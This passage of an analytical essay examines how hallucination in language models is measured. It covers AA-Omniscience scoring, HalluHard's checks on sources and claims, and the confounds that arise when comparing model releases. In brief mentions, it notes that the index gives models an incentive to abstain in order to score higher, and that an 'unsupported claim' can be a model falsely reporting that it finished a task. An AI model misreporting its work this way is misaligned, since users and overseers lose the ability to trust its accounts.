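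Press reports sometimes confuse the net score with the hallucination rate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate", but the article's evidence is the net score of 54. Argon had a lower hallucination rate on the same benchmark.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its general Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that refused every question would earn the full 5 points for not hallucinating. With its original accuracy of 39% and hallucination rate of 81%, GPT-5 would earn 3.9 + 0.95 = 4.85 points. Developers who want to rank higher in the index therefore have a reason to train models to abstain as well as to know more, and a model's score on this part can improve even if its recall doesn't.

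There is little sign that developers have trained on the test itself. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Models that had learned the answers to the public questions would score higher on those than on the private ones, but the average difference across 86 models was −0.2 points.

### Nonexistent sources and unsupported claims in HalluHard

HalluHard comes closer to separating fabrications from wrong details because Fan and colleagues check each cited source and the claim attributed to it separately. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. After each of the model's first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims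 with citations.

For the first three fields, an automatic judge extracts claims from the answers and searches the web for the cited sources. It can open full web pages and PDF files, which many earlier checkers couldn't. The judge then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and verifiable

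Unlike the ordinary definition, this one counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, but not a false claim that its source supports. For the programming questions, the judge instead marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function.

One of the paper's examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, and its title and authors are correct, but SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would miss this subtle error.

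To limit costs, Fan and colleagues tested 100 opening questions in each of the three cited fields and sampled up to five claims per response. They tested all 200 programming questions. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lowest average rate across the four fields without search, at 53.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest with search, at 30.2%. Because the rate covers only the claims a model makes, it doesn't show whether a model avoided errors by leaving out details.

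The researchers gave separate results for the two checks on research questions. The claims that cite a real source but fail the second check can be calculated by subtracting the claims with bad sources from all hallucinated claims:

| Model, research questions | Bad source | Claim unsupported | Real source, unsupported claim | The same, as a share of claims with real sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
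| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% | 24.3% |

Web search reduced bad sources by about four-fifths for both models. It reduced unsupported claims by 65% for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking. It hardly changed the share of all GPT-5.2-thinking claims that cited a real source but weren't supported by it. Search replaced many invented sources with real ones, but some of the claims citing those real sources were still unsupported.

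This experiment tests search, not retraining, because the models' parameters are the same with and without search. But it shows that two kinds of error can fall at very different rates. The unsupported claims also aren't all subtle errors. Some may slightly distort what a paper reports, and others may be unrelated to it.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models are worse at details than at sources because titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. Kalai and Vempala's theory makes a similar prediction about invented references and rarely stated facts. Another likely cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain part of the difference between them.

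The judge is probably accurate enough to detect the larger differences. Two people spent about ten hours independently checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of these decisions, and SAFE, an earlier checker that uses only search snippets, matched it on 81.8%. The judge matched the consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was right. Like other graders, it is therefore less reliable at checking whether a source supports a claim, which is the check that covers small errors.

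In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates also rose in later turns of a conversation, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. Tests with single questions don't measure these effects. In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that addresses half-known facts more directly. They wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The wording was the same for both, so the questions differed only in whether the item was real.

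The models abstained more often on invented items and gave more false answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training text, whereas an obscure real one may appear just enough for the model to guess. This would fit with what Ferrando and colleagues found, that models have internal features for familiar and unfamiliar names.

The experiment has only 50 questions of each type. The researchers also did not test what each model knew about the obscure items, so these may include both half-known and Unknown facts. The results are still direct evidence that a released model can be good at refusing questions about made-up subjects and much worse at handling obscure real ones.

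Whether reasoning increased abstention depended on the model. GPT-5.2-thinking abstained more than the version without thinking, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less with reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that reasoning training reduces abstention on average, so newer training may have avoided this reduction in some models.

### Developers' own figures

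Developers choose different tests to report. In Anand's compilation, OpenAI's figures include hallucination rates on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a test about people. Google's include accuracy on SimpleQA and on a test of faithfulness to supplied documents. The compilation lists no reported hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. These figures can't be combined into one ranking because they are based on different questions and denominators.

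The choice of prompts can affect the measured hallucination rate more than the choice of model. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models, including several versions of GPT-5, all answering without web access. Their rates on two sets of LongFact prompts and on FActScore biographies range from 0.8% to 37.7%. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models reach a rate of about 1% on LongFact, but GPT-5-thinking's average rate in HalluHard is 64.8%.

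The two tests count different things, since HalluHard also requires a correct citation for each claim. LongFact's prompts are mostly about subjects that many websites describe in detail, so they probably involve few half-known facts. A rate near 1% on such prompts leaves little room for improvement and is almost no evidence of how often models err on obscure subjects. The chart also doesn't separate wrong details from fabrications or show how many claims each model made.

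In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Google's 217-page safety report and noted that hallucinations were down. He criticised Google for comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example concerned sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the same practice would make any claimed reduction in hallucination difficult to interpret. He also found that Google did not explain some scores enough to make their meaning clear.

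Google claims improved honesty for Carbon and includes a test for "unsupported claims", according to Engadget. An unsupported claim could be a wrong fact from the model's memory, a statement that a supplied document doesn't support, or a false report that the model had finished a task. Only the first would be evidence about half-known facts, and even then readers would need to know how many claims the model made to interpret the result.

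### What changes between two releases

If a developer's new model made half as many false claims as its old one on the same prompts, with equal coverage and a perfect grader, users would benefit, but the comparison wouldn't show that retraining against hallucination caused the improvement. A new release may also have more parameters, more pre-training data, longer reasoning and access to search, and each can reduce errors without any change in the fine-tuning.

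HalluHard's average rates give a sense of how large these other effects can be:

| Difference | Models | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Size | GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 | 85.1% and 71.8% |
| Release | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 71.8% and 58.8% |
| Reasoning | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-thinking | 58.8% and 53.8% |
| Web search | GPT-5.2-thinking without and with search | 53.8% and 38.2% |

A comparison of GPT-5 with the searching version of GPT-5.2-thinking would show a reduction of 33.6 percentage points. Reasoning and search account for 20.6 of these. The other 13 come from the change of release, which could include better pre-training, a different size and any training against hallucination. The smallest and the standard GPT-5 also differ by about 13 points, so an improvement of this size could occur without a new method of reducing hallucination.

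Neither search nor more reasoning lowered the rate in every case. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average rate by about 30 points but slightly increased its rate on programming questions, from 25.7% to 29.0%. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can also help a model recall facts it already stores, so a longer reasoning budget may correct errors about facts the model recalls unreliably, without retraining.

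A leaderboard entry can include more than one model. Several Claude entries on AA-Omniscience are labeled "fallback", and one lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5. Apparently, a second model answers some of the requests. If so, the score measures both models together.

Jackson and colleagues' comparison of open models is a less direct clue. Larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates, and some small models did better on the index than larger ones. One would expect this pattern if size mainly determines how many facts a model can recall, and training has more influence on whether it answers when it can't recall one. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

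Developers could separate the effects by comparing saved versions of one model, as Becker and colleagues did with OLMo 3, using the same reasoning settings and no tools. Outsiders can usually test only the final versions of the largest commercial models.
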